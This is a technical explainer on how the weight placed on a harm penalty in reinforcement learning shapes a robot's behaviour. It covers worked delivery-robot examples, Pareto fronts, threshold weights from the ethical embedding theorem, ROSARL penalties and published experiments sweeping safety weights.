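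Any robot with finitely many situations and actions responds in steps like this. It has finitely many fixed, deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for any given weight. As w rises, the robot switches from one of these policies to another, and its expected harm stays constant between switches. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves this for a device that decides when to send readings over a limited channel. As the penalty on each transmission rises, the device's average transmission rate falls in steps.

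A complicated robot's behaviour may change in thousands of steps, most of them tiny. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) showed in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that neighbouring policies in this sequence almost always differ only in what the robot does in one situation. But a small change to the policy can still cause a large change in harm. For the delivery robot, that one situation could be the gate of the depot, where it turns left for the square or right for the service road.

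A planner for Mars landings shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, simulated a lander choosing where to aim on a real stretch of Martian terrain, with four million possible positions. The planner minimised the distance the rover would then drive to visit its science targets, plus a penalty for landing on rocks or steep slopes. With a penalty of 725, the lander aimed near target D, with a 0.990% risk of failure and an expected drive of 638 metres. Raising the penalty to 801 made it aim near target E instead, which cut the risk to 0.016% and lengthened the expected drive by only seven metres.

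The jump from D to E came at a penalty of about 800, and no value of the penalty produced a risk of 0.1%. Raising the penalty to 910 moved the aiming point only slightly and reduced the risk to 0.0094%. Someone who had seen only the behaviour above 801 would have little reason to expect a large change just below it.

### Compromises that no weight selects

On a graph with expected harm along the bottom and task value up the side, the slow route is at (0, 4), the middle one at (2, 5) and the fast one at (4, 10). All three are on the trade-off frontier, or Pareto front, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as the policies that no other policy beats on one objective while at least matching them on the rest. The middle route has less expected harm than the fast one and more task value than the slow one, so neither beats it in this sense.

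Policies with the same payoff lie on a straight line of slope w, because V = payoff + wC. The best policy is the last point a ruler touches as it slides up the graph at that slope. This is the fast route when the ruler is nearly flat and the slow route when it is steep. The line joining these two points has a slope of 6/4 = 1.5, so the best policy switches from the fast route to the slow one at w = 1.5.

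At an expected harm of 2, this line passes through a task value of 7. The middle route has a task value of 5, which puts it below the line, so the robot never takes it at any weight. If its task value were 8, it would be above the line, and the robot would take it at every weight between 1 and 2.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the policies that the ruler can reach the convex hull. In ordinary geometry, the term means the whole area inside a rubber band stretched around the points, but only the upper left edge matters here, where task value is high and harm is low. Every policy on the hull that is best for some set of positive weights is also on the frontier, but the frontier can contain others, such as the middle route.

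People may have good reasons to want one of these others. In the survey's example, a mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or one that has both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it serves clients with different interests, even though no pair of weights would select it. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe a similar case of a self-driving car that must balance speed against comfort.

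Choosing the delivery robot's middle route over the slow one means accepting two more units of harm for one more unit of task value, so each of those units of harm can count for at most 0.5 units of task value. Choosing it over the fast route means giving up five units of task value to avoid two units of harm, so each of those must count for at least 2.5. Both can hold if the first two units of harm matter much less than the next two. That could be reasonable if the first two were scuffed shoes and the next two were sprained ankles, but then it would be better to measure harm differently. The choice is harder to justify if all four units are equally bad.

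A designer who still wants the middle route can use a score that isn't a weighted sum, such as the Chebyshev score. This score multiplies a policy's shortfall from an ideal on each objective by a weight and keeps only the larger result. The robot picks the policy with the lowest score. Suppose the ideal is a task value of 10 and zero harm, and harm has a weight of 2 and task value a weight of 1. The fast route scores 8 for its harm, and the slow route scores 6 for its shortfall in task value. The middle route scores 5, the larger of 5 for task value and 4 for harm, so the robot takes it.

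The drawback, according to the survey, is that such a score no longer adds up from one step to the next, as standard learning methods require it to. It may not work well in practice either. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested both kinds of score on problems that included a game where a submarine must travel further to reach more valuable treasure. They trained a learner at 11 weightings of treasure against time. Across their experiments, learners using either kind of score tended to find solutions in only some regions of the frontier, and often lost good solutions they had already found.

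The designer can also fill the dent by letting the robot choose at random. If the robot tosses a coin each morning between the fast and slow routes, its task value averages 7 and its harm averages 2. That is two more units of task value than the middle route gives, for the same harm, so the middle route is no longer on the frontier once the designer allows coin tosses. Li and colleagues proved that, with such policies included, the achievable combinations form a shape without dents, whose corners are policies with no randomness. With two objectives, the designer never needs to mix more than two of these corner policies, according to a theorem in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

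*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) points out that weighted sums can then find every policy on the frontier, but the weight alone cannot make the robot choose a particular mixture of the fast and slow routes. At w = 1.5, every mixture has a payoff of 4, so the robot has no reason to toss a fair coin rather than always take the fast route. At any other weight, it takes the same route every day. The designer would have to choose the odds separately, or set a limit on harm that determines them.

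A coin toss is also sometimes a poor substitute for a compromise. The survey mentions medical treatment, where deciding by chance may be unethical. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery company that serves two large clients and picks one at random for each run. On average it treats them equally, but every run leaves one without a delivery, and that client may take its business elsewhere.

### When the response is smooth

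A robot that chooses its speed has infinitely many options, and its behaviour can change gradually. Suppose the robot travels one unit of distance at speed v. The trip takes 1/v, so its task value is −1/v. Let the expected harm be kv², because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed. The number k depends on how dangerous the surroundings are. The payoff is

−1/v − wkv²

Driving slightly faster saves time at a rate of 1/v² and adds to the penalty at a rate of 2wkv. The best speed is where these balance:

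1/v² = 2wkv, so v = (2wk)^(−1/3)

Below this speed, the time saved by going faster is worth more than the extra penalty, and above it the reverse is true. Multiplying the weight by eight halves the speed, because the cube root of eight is two. This doubles the travel time and reduces the harm to a quarter. With k = 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Weight w | Speed v | Travel time 1/v | Expected harm kv² | Penalty wkv² |
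|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.031 | 2 |

The first eightfold increase in the weight removes 0.375 units of harm and adds one unit of time. The second removes only 0.094 units of harm and adds two more units of time. Doubling the weight makes the robot 21% slower and cuts the harm by 37%. No finite weight brings the harm to zero here, whereas any weight above 1.5 does in the route example.

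The penalty in the last column grows as the weight rises, even though the robot causes less harm, because the weight rises faster than the harm falls. The penalty could easily mislead an engineer comparing training runs at different weights, so the harm itself is a better measure.

On the graph, the possible speeds form a curve with no dents or straight stretches. The ruler touches this curve at a single point for each slope, so a small change in the safety weight tilts the ruler slightly and changes the chosen speed only slightly. A robot that chooses both its route and its speed may change its behaviour gradually, with occasional jumps that can look odd to an observer.

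Suppose the robot in the table can also take a service road of the same length, where any given speed causes an eighth as much harm, but where it must first wait 1.5 units of time at a gate. Just below w = 8, it crosses the square at a speed of about 0.5, with an expected harm of about 0.125. Just above w = 8, it takes the service road at a speed of about 1, with an expected harm of about 0.063. Raising the weight past 8 therefore roughly doubles the robot's speed and halves the expected harm, so a bystander who judged its caution by its speed would wrongly conclude that the higher weight had made it less cautious.

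### When a higher weight does not make the robot safer

The proof assumes that the robot finds the best policy at each weight, that C measures the harm that matters, and that the task rewards don't change with the weight. If any of these assumptions is false, a higher weight can fail to help, or even do damage.

Real robots rarely find the exact optimum. Suppose the delivery robot's learning algorithm accepts any policy whose payoff is within 0.5 of the best. At w = 1.4, the fast route has a payoff of 4.4 and the slow route 4, so the robot might settle on the slow route. At w = 1.6, the fast route has a payoff of 3.6 and the slow route still 4, so it might settle on the fast one. Raising the weight would then have increased the expected harm from 0 to 4.

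Adding the two inequalities again, with an error of up to ε allowed in each, shows how bad this can get:

C₂ ≤ C₁ + 2ε/(w₂ − w₁)

With ε = 0.5, raising the safety weight from 1.4 to 1.6 could add as much as five units of harm, while raising it from 1 to 3 could add at most half a unit. A large increase is therefore more reliable than a small one if the error stays the same size.

The error may grow with the weight. *CSPO* (2026) warns that heavy penalties can make the learning signal noisier, and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) adds that they may make the calculations unstable when the robot has to approximate the value of its situation. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) used this effect to choose a penalty for simulated cars and a simulated chemical plant, starting at 100 and doubling it until the share of safe runs began to fall.

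Better optimisation doesn't help if the harm term leaves out a kind of harm. For example, a robot might reach a doorway while people are using it as an emergency exit, with a harm term that counts only collisions. If it drives on through the doorway, the task value is 3 and the expected collision harm is 1. If it stops in the doorway until everyone has gone, the task value is 2 and there are no collisions, but it traps people inside, which does 5 units of harm that the robot doesn't count.

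This robot drives on at weights below 1 and stops, blocking the exit, at weights above 1. When it switches to stopping, the harm counted in its payoff function falls from 1 to 0, as the proof requires, but the actual harm rises from 1 to 5. Raising the weight to 100 only increases the payoff advantage of stopping. If the designer also counted the harm from blocking the exit, stopping would have a payoff of 2 − 5w and driving on 3 − w, so the robot would drive on at every weight.

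Even when the harm term includes the right harms, the estimates of their size can be wrong. If the delivery robot estimates the harm on the fast route at 1 instead of 4, it keeps going through the square until the weight reaches 6, so increasing the weight from 1 to 5 would make nobody any safer.

Rescaling the task rewards can cancel out a higher safety weight. If engineers double the delivery robot's weight from 2 to 4 but also triple its task rewards, the effective weight falls to 4/3, and the robot goes back to crossing the square. A regulator who asked only for the weight would see an increase even though the robot had become more dangerous.

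The extra reward may also come from the learning algorithm itself. Many algorithms give the robot a bonus for varying its choices, so that it keeps exploring, and engineers set the size of this bonus with a number called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* shows, in a simulated walk beside a cliff, that a high enough temperature makes the bonus outweigh any fixed penalty for falling. Raising the penalty and the temperature together may therefore produce a robot that falls more often.

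The scale of the harm matters in the same way. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes a learner whose whole task was to explore while avoiding holes. When the researchers lowered the harm value assigned to falling into a hole, they needed a larger weight to get similar results. A smaller increase would still have raised the safety weight, but left the learner with less reason to avoid holes than before.

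## How large must the weight be to rule out avoidable harm?

When the delivery robot can choose between the fast, middle and slow routes, it stays out of the square if its safety weight is above 1.5. This is its threshold weight, above which every payoff-maximising policy avoids all avoidable harm. A robot with finitely many policies always has a threshold, and a short calculation gives its value.

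### Deriving the threshold

Some harm may be unavoidable, so call a policy safe if it causes the least expected harm the robot can achieve, Cₛ. Several policies may be safe in this sense, and Vₛ is the highest task value among them. An unsafe policy has some task value V and an expected harm C that is larger than Cₛ. The best safe policy beats it if

Vₛ − wCₛ > V − wC

Collecting the harm on one side and the task value on the other gives

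w(C − Cₛ) > V − Vₛ

The extra harm C − Cₛ is positive, so dividing by it gives

w > (V − Vₛ)/(C − Cₛ)

The right-hand side is the task value the unsafe policy gains per unit of added harm. The safety weight has to exceed this ratio for every unsafe policy, so the threshold is the largest ratio, or zero if no unsafe policy gains task value. At exactly the threshold, a safe and an unsafe policy tie.

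For the delivery robot, the ratio is (10 − 4)/4 = 1.5 for the fast route and (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5 for the middle one, so the threshold is 1.5. If a blind corner gave the slow route an expected harm of 1, the fast route would cause only 3 more units of harm than the slow one. The threshold would then rise to 6/3 = 2, and no weight would remove the harm at the corner.

A slightly dangerous shortcut can raise the threshold far more than a very dangerous one. Suppose the robot can also use a lane behind the market stalls where it rarely meets anyone, with a task value of 4.5 and an expected harm of 0.01. The lane gains 0.5 units of task value over the slow route, so its ratio of task value gained to harm added is 0.5/0.01 = 50. The robot now leaves the square at a weight of about 1.4 and uses the lane until the weight passes 50. Nearly all the expected harm is gone at 1.4, and the higher weight is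 needed only to remove the last 0.01.

Letting the robot choose at random doesn't change the threshold. The expected payoff of a coin toss between two routes is the average of their payoffs, so if every unsafe route has a lower payoff than the safe one, any random choice that could select an unsafe route also has a lower expected payoff.

### The ethical embedding theorem

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, proved a theorem of this kind for agents that should do good as well as avoid harm. Their agent has three scores: one for its task, one that penalises it for breaking norms, and one that rewards praiseworthy acts. They call a policy ethical if it does as well as possible on both moral scores at once, and ethical-optimal if no other ethical policy has a higher task value.

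The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. If at least one ethical policy exists, some finite weight on the two moral scores makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this way of combining the scores "ethical embedding". In the payoff V − wC, their C is penalties minus praise, so a missed chance to do good counts as harm.

The proof begins with an unethical policy that is optimal at some weight. Its advantage in task value over an ethical policy is fixed, while its moral disadvantage is multiplied by the weight, so above some higher weight it always scores lower than the ethical policy. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so these weights have a maximum, and above it no unethical deterministic policy is optimal. Some deterministic policy must still be optimal, so it must be an ethical one. The ethical policies all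 have the same moral scores, so the one with the most task value is optimal.

Above the threshold, the agent behaves as if avoiding harm had lexical priority, because no task reward in that problem is large enough to outweigh any avoidable harm. With the same weight, the agent might accept avoidable harm in a new task with larger rewards.

The condition that an ethical policy exists is stricter than the philosophical principle that "ought implies can", because the agent must be able to get the best possible result on both moral scores with the same policy. Suppose a robot can save a drowning person only by pushing somebody else off a bridge. Rescuing earns the most praise and staying put breaks the fewest norms, so neither policy is ethical in the theorem's sense. The weighted sum still ranks them. If a rescue earns one point and a push loses one point, the two cancel at every weight, and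 the ranking depends only on the package.

### Computing the weight

Listing every policy and its ratio is impractical even for a simple robot, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid this by considering only policies on the convex hull, those that are optimal at some weight. The delivery robot's middle route is never optimal, so it can't be the unsafe route that determines how large the weight must be.

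The algorithm has three steps. The first computes the relevant part of the hull with convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration works backwards from the consequences of each action and stores one number per state, the best total reward the agent can still get from there. The hull version stores every combination of task value and moral value that could be best at some weight. The second step picks the policies with the highest moral total in every state.

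The third step finds a weight at which these policies beat all the others on the hull. Each remaining policy gives one inequality for each state, and the weight is the only unknown in all of them, so the algorithm can solve them separately and keep the largest answer. At that weight there is still a tie, so the algorithm adds a small positive amount to break it. The designer can then solve the resulting single-reward problem with any standard learning algorithm. Most of the computing time goes into the first step, which computes the hull and takes on the order of n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration when the hull has n policies.

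### The Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrated this on a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent can throw the garbage at a neighbour or push it to a bin. It earns 20 points for reaching the goal and loses a point on every other move. It also loses 10 moral points for hitting the neighbour and earns 10 for using the bin. Three policies are each optimal at some weight.

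| Policy | Task value | Norm score | Praise score | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws garbage at the neighbour | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | w is below 0.24 |
| Regimented: hits nobody, ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | w is between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Ethical: uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | w is above 0.7 |

The optimal policy switches from unethical to regimented at w = 0.24, where 4.67 − 10w = 2.27, and from regimented to ethical at w = 0.7, where 2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w. The threshold formula also gives 0.7. Compared with the ethical policy, the unethical one gains 4.08 units of task value but scores 12.4 units lower morally, a ratio of 0.33. The regimented one gains 1.68 and scores 2.4 lower, a ratio of 0.7.

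The policy that sets the threshold therefore hurts nobody. A designer who only wants the agent to stop hitting its neighbour can use any weight above 0.24. The only further effect of raising the weight to 0.7 is that the garbage ends up in the bin. Whether a weight between 0.24 and 0.7 rules out avoidable harm depends on whether leaving litter on the ground is a harm or merely a missed good deed.

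Task value falls sharply, from 4.67 to 0.59, but full civility seems to delay the agent by only two moves. The numbers fit an agent that reaches its goal on its fourth, fifth or sixth move and values a reward 30% less for each move it has to wait. The same discounting reduces the 10 points for using the bin to 2.4.

At a weight of 0.71, just above the threshold, the ethical policy has a payoff of about 2.29, compared with 2.27 for the regimented one. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, still learned to use the bin, so a lead of 0.02 is enough in a game this small.

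### Why the bridge robot needs a larger weight

The 0.7 comes from the agent's starting position, but the algorithm requires a weight that works in every state. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz found that this difference can matter a lot. She ran the algorithm on a simulated robot that delivers a package across a bridge on a seven-by-seven grid. The robot earns rewards for delivering the package and for pulling people out of the water, and it receives a penalty for pushing anyone in.

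If the robot always starts from the same corner, the algorithm returns a weight of 0.53. For the robot to behave ethically from every state, the weight has to be 3.56, nearly seven times as large. The larger weight is needed because in one state the robot is about to reach its delivery point and has to turn back to rescue people from the water.

A simplified version with invented distances shows why turning back loses so much task value. A delivery and a rescue are each worth 1, every step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and the run ends with the delivery. From the start, the robot can deliver on step 10, which is worth 0.35. Or it can rescue someone on step 8, worth 0.43, and deliver on step 14, worth 0.23. Skipping the rescue gains 0.12 of task value and loses 0.43 of rescue value, so the threshold weight is 0.12/0.43 = 0.28.

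If the robot is instead one step from the delivery point and the person is ten steps behind it, delivering at once is worth 0.90. If it turns back, the rescue is worth 0.35, and the delivery comes on step 21 and is worth 0.11. The threshold rises to 0.79/0.35, or about 2.3, because turning back loses more of the delivery's value and a more distant rescue is worth less.

In another of Dargasz's worlds, the trained robot walked around its delivery point while somebody was in the water. She attributes this to the rule that a delivery ends the run, because stepping on that square would have made the rescue impossible. However, letting the run continue would not necessarily lower the weight required. In the invented example, the robot could then deliver first and reach the person two steps later. This would lower the value of the rescue by only 0.066 and gain 0.79 of task value, so the threshold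 would rise to about 12. That seems a high weight for preventing a two-step delay if the person is in no danger of drowning.

Dargasz trained a neural network on the bridge world with a weight of 3.45, although the algorithm had returned 3.56, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover states that need a weight above 3.45. In 1,000 test runs, the robot still made every delivery, pushed nobody, and carried out a rescue in all 874 runs in which someone fell in. Optimal behaviour could differ between the two weights only in states whose threshold lies between them, and the test runs may seldom have reached such a state. The result is good evidence that the robot learned to rescue people, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

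### A penalty for tasks not yet known

A weight computed this way is specific to one task, so a designer who changes the task rewards must recompute it. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for a penalty that would work for every task in a given environment, as long as the reward per step stays within a known range. In their setting, a run ends when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, such as lava. A safe policy minimizes the chance of an unsafe ending. Expected harm is then that chance, and the penalty for an unsafe ending serves as the safety weight.

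Their formula amounts to taking the worst case in both halves of the threshold ratio. The top half is the task value an unsafe policy might gain. They bound it by the gap between the highest and lowest reward per step, multiplied by the diameter D, the largest number of steps that any policy is expected to take before the run ends. The bottom half is the extra chance of an unsafe ending. They bound this from below by the environment's controllability K, the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of ending safely. Any penalty larger than

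(highest reward − lowest reward) × D/K

is then sufficient, provided that it is also worse than the lowest ordinary reward. Pairs of policies that are equally safe have to be left out when working out K, or it would be zero wherever two routes carry the same risk.

In their smallest example, the agent loses one point per move, the goal is two moves away and an unsafe state is one move away. If the agent also loses just one point for entering the unsafe state, it goes there, because it would lose two points by going to the goal. When outcomes are certain, K is 1, so the formula gives 1 × 2/1 = 2, and the agent goes to the goal if the penalty for entering the unsafe state is above 2. If actions were so unreliable that K fell to 0.5 while D stayed the same, the formula would give 4.

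Nangue Tasse and colleagues overstate their result when they describe this penalty as an exact bound and say that anything smaller makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards. If the quickest route is also the safest, the agent takes it without any penalty, and their own example includes cases in which a smaller penalty was enough. The formula gives a safe choice for a designer who doesn't yet know the task, but the penalty will be larger than necessary for many particular tasks.

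D and K are hard to measure, so in practice the agent estimates the penalty while it learns. It records the highest and lowest total rewards it has predicted from any state and uses the gap between them as the penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. This treats K as 1. In an unpredictable environment, accidents push the lowest prediction down, which widens the gap and raises the penalty.

The researchers tested this on a grid with lava, where the agent sometimes slipped and moved at random. When slips were more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty but still failed more often, because it started right beside the lava and some falls were unavoidable. With penalties set by hand, small ones produced unsafe behaviour and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty did reasonably well on both safety and learning speed. The method also sharply reduced collisions in a harder simulation,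 in which a robot steered between obstacles.

The formula covers only harms that end the run, and it treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that a designer might want to distinguish, for example, breaking a vase from hitting a baby. They suggest scaling the penalty for each harm, but the designer would then have to choose weights again.

### Several values, several agents

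A robot may have to respect more than one value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a ranking of values, using linear programming to help find the weights. Its example is a self-driving car with the values of safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own task). The car's behaviour depends on how the designer ranks the three.

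The weights in such a ranking depend on each other. Suppose safety comes first, then comfort, then the task, and comfort needs a weight of 5 to outrank the task. If the safest manoeuvre avoids 0.5 units of harm but causes 3 units of discomfort, the discomfort lowers the payoff by 15. Safety then needs a weight above 15/0.5 = 30, even if the choice of manoeuvre doesn't affect the task value. Raising the comfort weight to 10 would double this threshold to 60. Each value has to outweigh everything below it, so a long ranking can need very large weights at the top.

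With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An exact method for finding the weight exists here too, but it assumes that every agent sees the whole situation and that learning reaches the optimum. Exact calculation is slow even for one agent. On Dargasz's enlarged map of nine by nine squares, with three bridges and four people, the algorithm had not produced a weight after two hours.

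Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, gave up the guarantee so that their method could handle larger problems. They tested it on a game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, in which five agents gather apples and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents pick up an apple on 85% of their attempts and inefficient agents on 15%, so the inefficient ones survive only if the others put apples in a shared donation box. An agent with enough apples earns 0.7 moral points for donating one and loses 1 point for taking one from the box.

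The method first trains the agents to put the moral score strictly ahead of their own scores. The group's moral total after this training is the target that a suitable weight should reproduce. The method then searches for that weight by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 10. It starts by training the agents at a weight of 5. If their moral total comes within 4 points of the target, it searches the lower half of the range next, and otherwise the upper half. After six rounds of training, the search settled on 2.5 for a group with two efficient agents and about 1.72 for one with four.

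When new agents were trained separately at these weights, all five survived in 100% of runs in the first group and 98% in the second, compared with 10% and 66% when the moral weight was zero. Weights of 5 or more lowered the agents' own rewards and hardly improved their moral scores.

The search assumes that if one weight works, every larger weight works too. That holds for a single agent that finds the exact optimum, but several imperfect learners could settle into a different equilibrium at a higher weight. The tolerance of 4 points is also fairly loose, at about a tenth of the target in the first group and a seventh in the second. This probably matters little in a game about apples, but a designer who wants to rule out injuries would need to know what the shortfall consists of.

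### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem relies on there being a largest ratio, which may not exist when there are infinitely many policies. Suppose a robot passing a pedestrian can cut into their space by any distance s from 0 to 1, which gains s units of task value and causes s² units of expected harm. The ratio of gain to harm is s/s² = 1/s, which grows without limit as s approaches zero. For any weight w of at least 0.5, the payoff s − ws² is highest at s = 1/(2w), where the expected harm is 1/(4w²). That harm is 0.25 at a weight of 1 and 0.0025 at a weight of 10, and no finite weight reduces it to zero. The robot that slowed down as its safety weight rose had the same problem.

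A smooth choice doesn't always have this effect. If the harm were s instead of s², the ratio would be 1 at every distance, and any weight above 1 would keep the robot out of the pedestrian's space. No finite weight is enough when the first small step away from safety adds almost no harm compared with the task performance it gains. This is a realistic concern for robots because collision energy grows with the square of speed.

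Dividing distances and speeds into steps, as simulators often do, can obscure the problem. If the passing robot can choose s only in steps of 0.1, the smallest intrusion has a ratio of 10, so any weight above 10 rules out harm. With steps of 0.01, the threshold is 100. A designer who finds a threshold in a simulator should therefore check whether it changes with finer steps.

The model of the environment can also be wrong. A weight of 2 is enough for a delivery robot until it finds the lane behind the stalls, which its designer didn't know about. The weight then needs to be 25 times as large. Dargasz had too many states to list, so she sampled them by placing the robot and the people at random and letting the robot take random actions. If the sample missed the state that required the largest weight, the calculated weight was too low.

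Small changes to her worlds also changed the threshold. Moving the place where people fell in raised it from 1.95 to 2.2, and moving a person from the left bridge to the right one raised it from 1.95 to 2.49. In the first changed world, the robot trained before the change made a rescue in only 61 of the 791 runs in which someone needed one. In the second, the robot trained with the left bridge blocked pushed people off the right one 195 times in 1,000 runs. Both did well after retraining with the new weights. But these failures don't show that the old weights were too small, because the old policies were also adapted to the old maps. Retraining the robots on the new maps with the old weights would have been a fairer test.

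Finally, the learner may not find the optimum. If its learning algorithm can settle for any policy within ε of the best payoff, the safe policy has to win by more than ε, and the condition on the weight becomes

w > (V − Vₛ + ε)/(C − Cₛ)

for every unsafe policy. With ε = 0.5, the weight needed in the Public Civility Game rises from 0.7 to (1.68 + 0.5)/2.4 = 0.91. For the delivery robot with the lane, it doubles from 50 to 100. The correction is largest for policies that add very little harm, which are often the ones that set the threshold in the first place.

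The theorem covers only the policy an agent ends up with, so even a learner that reaches the optimum may cause harm before it gets there. An agent that learns by trial and error will usually throw garbage at its neighbour a few times before it learns that doing so lowers its payoff.

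## What does a heavier safety weight cost in practice?

Above the threshold weight, a robot that finds its best policy gives up only as much task value as avoiding harm requires. Robots that learn by trial and error can lose more, because some stop attempting the task. Others still cause harm at weights that seem heavy enough to prevent it. Designers usually retrain the robot at several weights to see which of these outcomes occurs.

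### Early experiments

In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that trains a robot to keep its expected harm under a fixed limit. For comparison, they also trained robots with fixed weights on safety, including a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized whenever it left a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a weight of 1, the robot earned plenty of reward but incurred massive penalties. With a weight of 5, it kept the penalties low but never learned to earn any reward.

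The result at a weight of 5 is odd, because the robot could have earned some reward by running inside the safe zone. Doing so would have incurred no safety penalty, so it beats standing still at every weight. The robot had probably not found its best policy, and it lost more reward than safety required.

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues varied a similar number in the video game Pac-Man in 2019. They trained one policy to maximise the score and derived another from examples of play that followed a rule against eating ghosts. A third program chose which policy to follow before every move. A parameter between 0 and 1 set how much this program's reward depended on the rule rather than the score. As they raised the parameter, Pac-Man ate fewer ghosts and scored less.

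Both policies had been trained to play before they were combined, so a high setting could make Pac-Man forgo points but could not stop him from learning to move around the maze. Achiam's four-legged robot, by contrast, had to learn to run while being penalized.

### Twenty-five weights on eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how harm and reward changed across a range of safety weights. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks at 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs for each combination of task and weight, or 2,000 runs in total. In four of the tasks, a small robot moved around a flat surface, and harm was measured by contact with forbidden objects or areas. In the other four, a legged robot ran as fast as it could, and harm was measured by breaches of a speed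 limit.

Average harm fell in all eight tasks as the safety weight rose, consistent with the proof for perfect optimisers. Average reward also fell, except over small ranges of the weight in two tasks, where it rose slightly. Spoor and colleagues suspect that these increases come from smoothing very noisy results.

The table gives the averages at two weights for each task, one chosen to meet a strict limit on harm and the other a looser limit. Rewards are not comparable between tasks.

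| Task | Harm, heavier weight | Reward, heavier weight | Harm, lighter weight | Reward, lighter weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3.9 | 43.4 | 4.8 | 45.2 |
| Goal | 8.5 | 5.8 | 25.5 | 23.8 |
| Button | 11.4 | 0.3 | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| Push | 11.9 | 0.9 | 28.1 | 5.0 |
| Hopper | 6.3 | 1,292 | 429 | 1,980 |
| Walker | 3.0 | 2,669 | 410 | 4,334 |
| Half-cheetah | 4.8 | 2,862 | 284 | 4,089 |
| Ant | 0.5 | −2,602 | 506 | 4,023 |

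Reducing harm took a much larger share of the reward in some tasks than in others. The walker's harm fell by 99% and its reward by 38%. In the Goal task, the robot's harm fell by 67% and its reward by 76%.

The reward lost per unit of harm avoided also varied. The hopper lost a lot of reward as harm fell to 300 from higher levels, little as it fell from 300 to 25, and a lot again below 25. A curve that is steep, then flat, then steep again has a dent, and a perfect optimiser of a weighted sum would not end up in the dent. So either some of the hoppers fell short of their best policy or the smoothing distorted the curve.

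The ant's average reward of −2,602 had a standard deviation of 6,697 across the ten runs, so at least one run must have gone disastrously wrong. The average is therefore certainly not a measure of the reward lost by making the ant safer. When Spoor and colleagues instead let the software adjust the weight during training, the ant earned 3,332 with an average harm of 18.6, still very low next to 506.

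Harm could vary widely between training runs even at the same weight. At the lighter weight, the half-cheetah's harm averaged 284, with a standard deviation of 428. A designer who trained only one robot at that weight might have got a nearly harmless one, but would have learned little about how much harm the next would do.

The weights do not transfer to other robots. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the learning signals so that reward and harm influenced the policy equally at a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, harm accounted for ten elevenths of the total influence. The actual exchange rate between reward and harm, w, was the stated weight multiplied by a ratio that kept changing during training.

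*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a coarser sweep, with eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The researchers wanted the heaviest weight at which an agent kept more than 75% of the reward it earned without any penalty. None of the eight qualified in a task called CarGoal, so the researchers used 0.3, which came closest. They tested nothing between 0 and 0.3, so a suitable weight may well exist there.

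### Changing the weight on the road

A tenfold change in the collision penalty had only a small effect on the simulated cars in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). The researchers trained one neural network with penalties drawn at random between 0 and 3, and gave it the current penalty as an input so that they could change the penalty without retraining. When they cut the penalty from 3 to 0.3, collisions that were the car's fault rose from 3.7% to 4.9%, and its average speed rose by about 2%.

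That is twelve more collisions in a thousand scenarios, few enough that chance could explain much of the difference. The adjustable number was cut to a tenth, but the full penalty for a collision fell by less because it also included a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. At 9 metres per second, the full penalty fell from 3.9 to 1.2, a little under a third of its earlier value.

Removing the separate penalty for closing in too fast on the car ahead raised the collision rate by 1.1 percentage points, almost the same as the lighter collision penalty did. It also raised the average speed by 0.74 metres per second, over three times as much as the lighter collision penalty did. Halving the speed above which the car was penalised slowed it by 2.23 metres per second and prevented hardly any collisions. On these numbers, the car lost much less speed per crash avoided by keeping its distance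 than by driving slowly.

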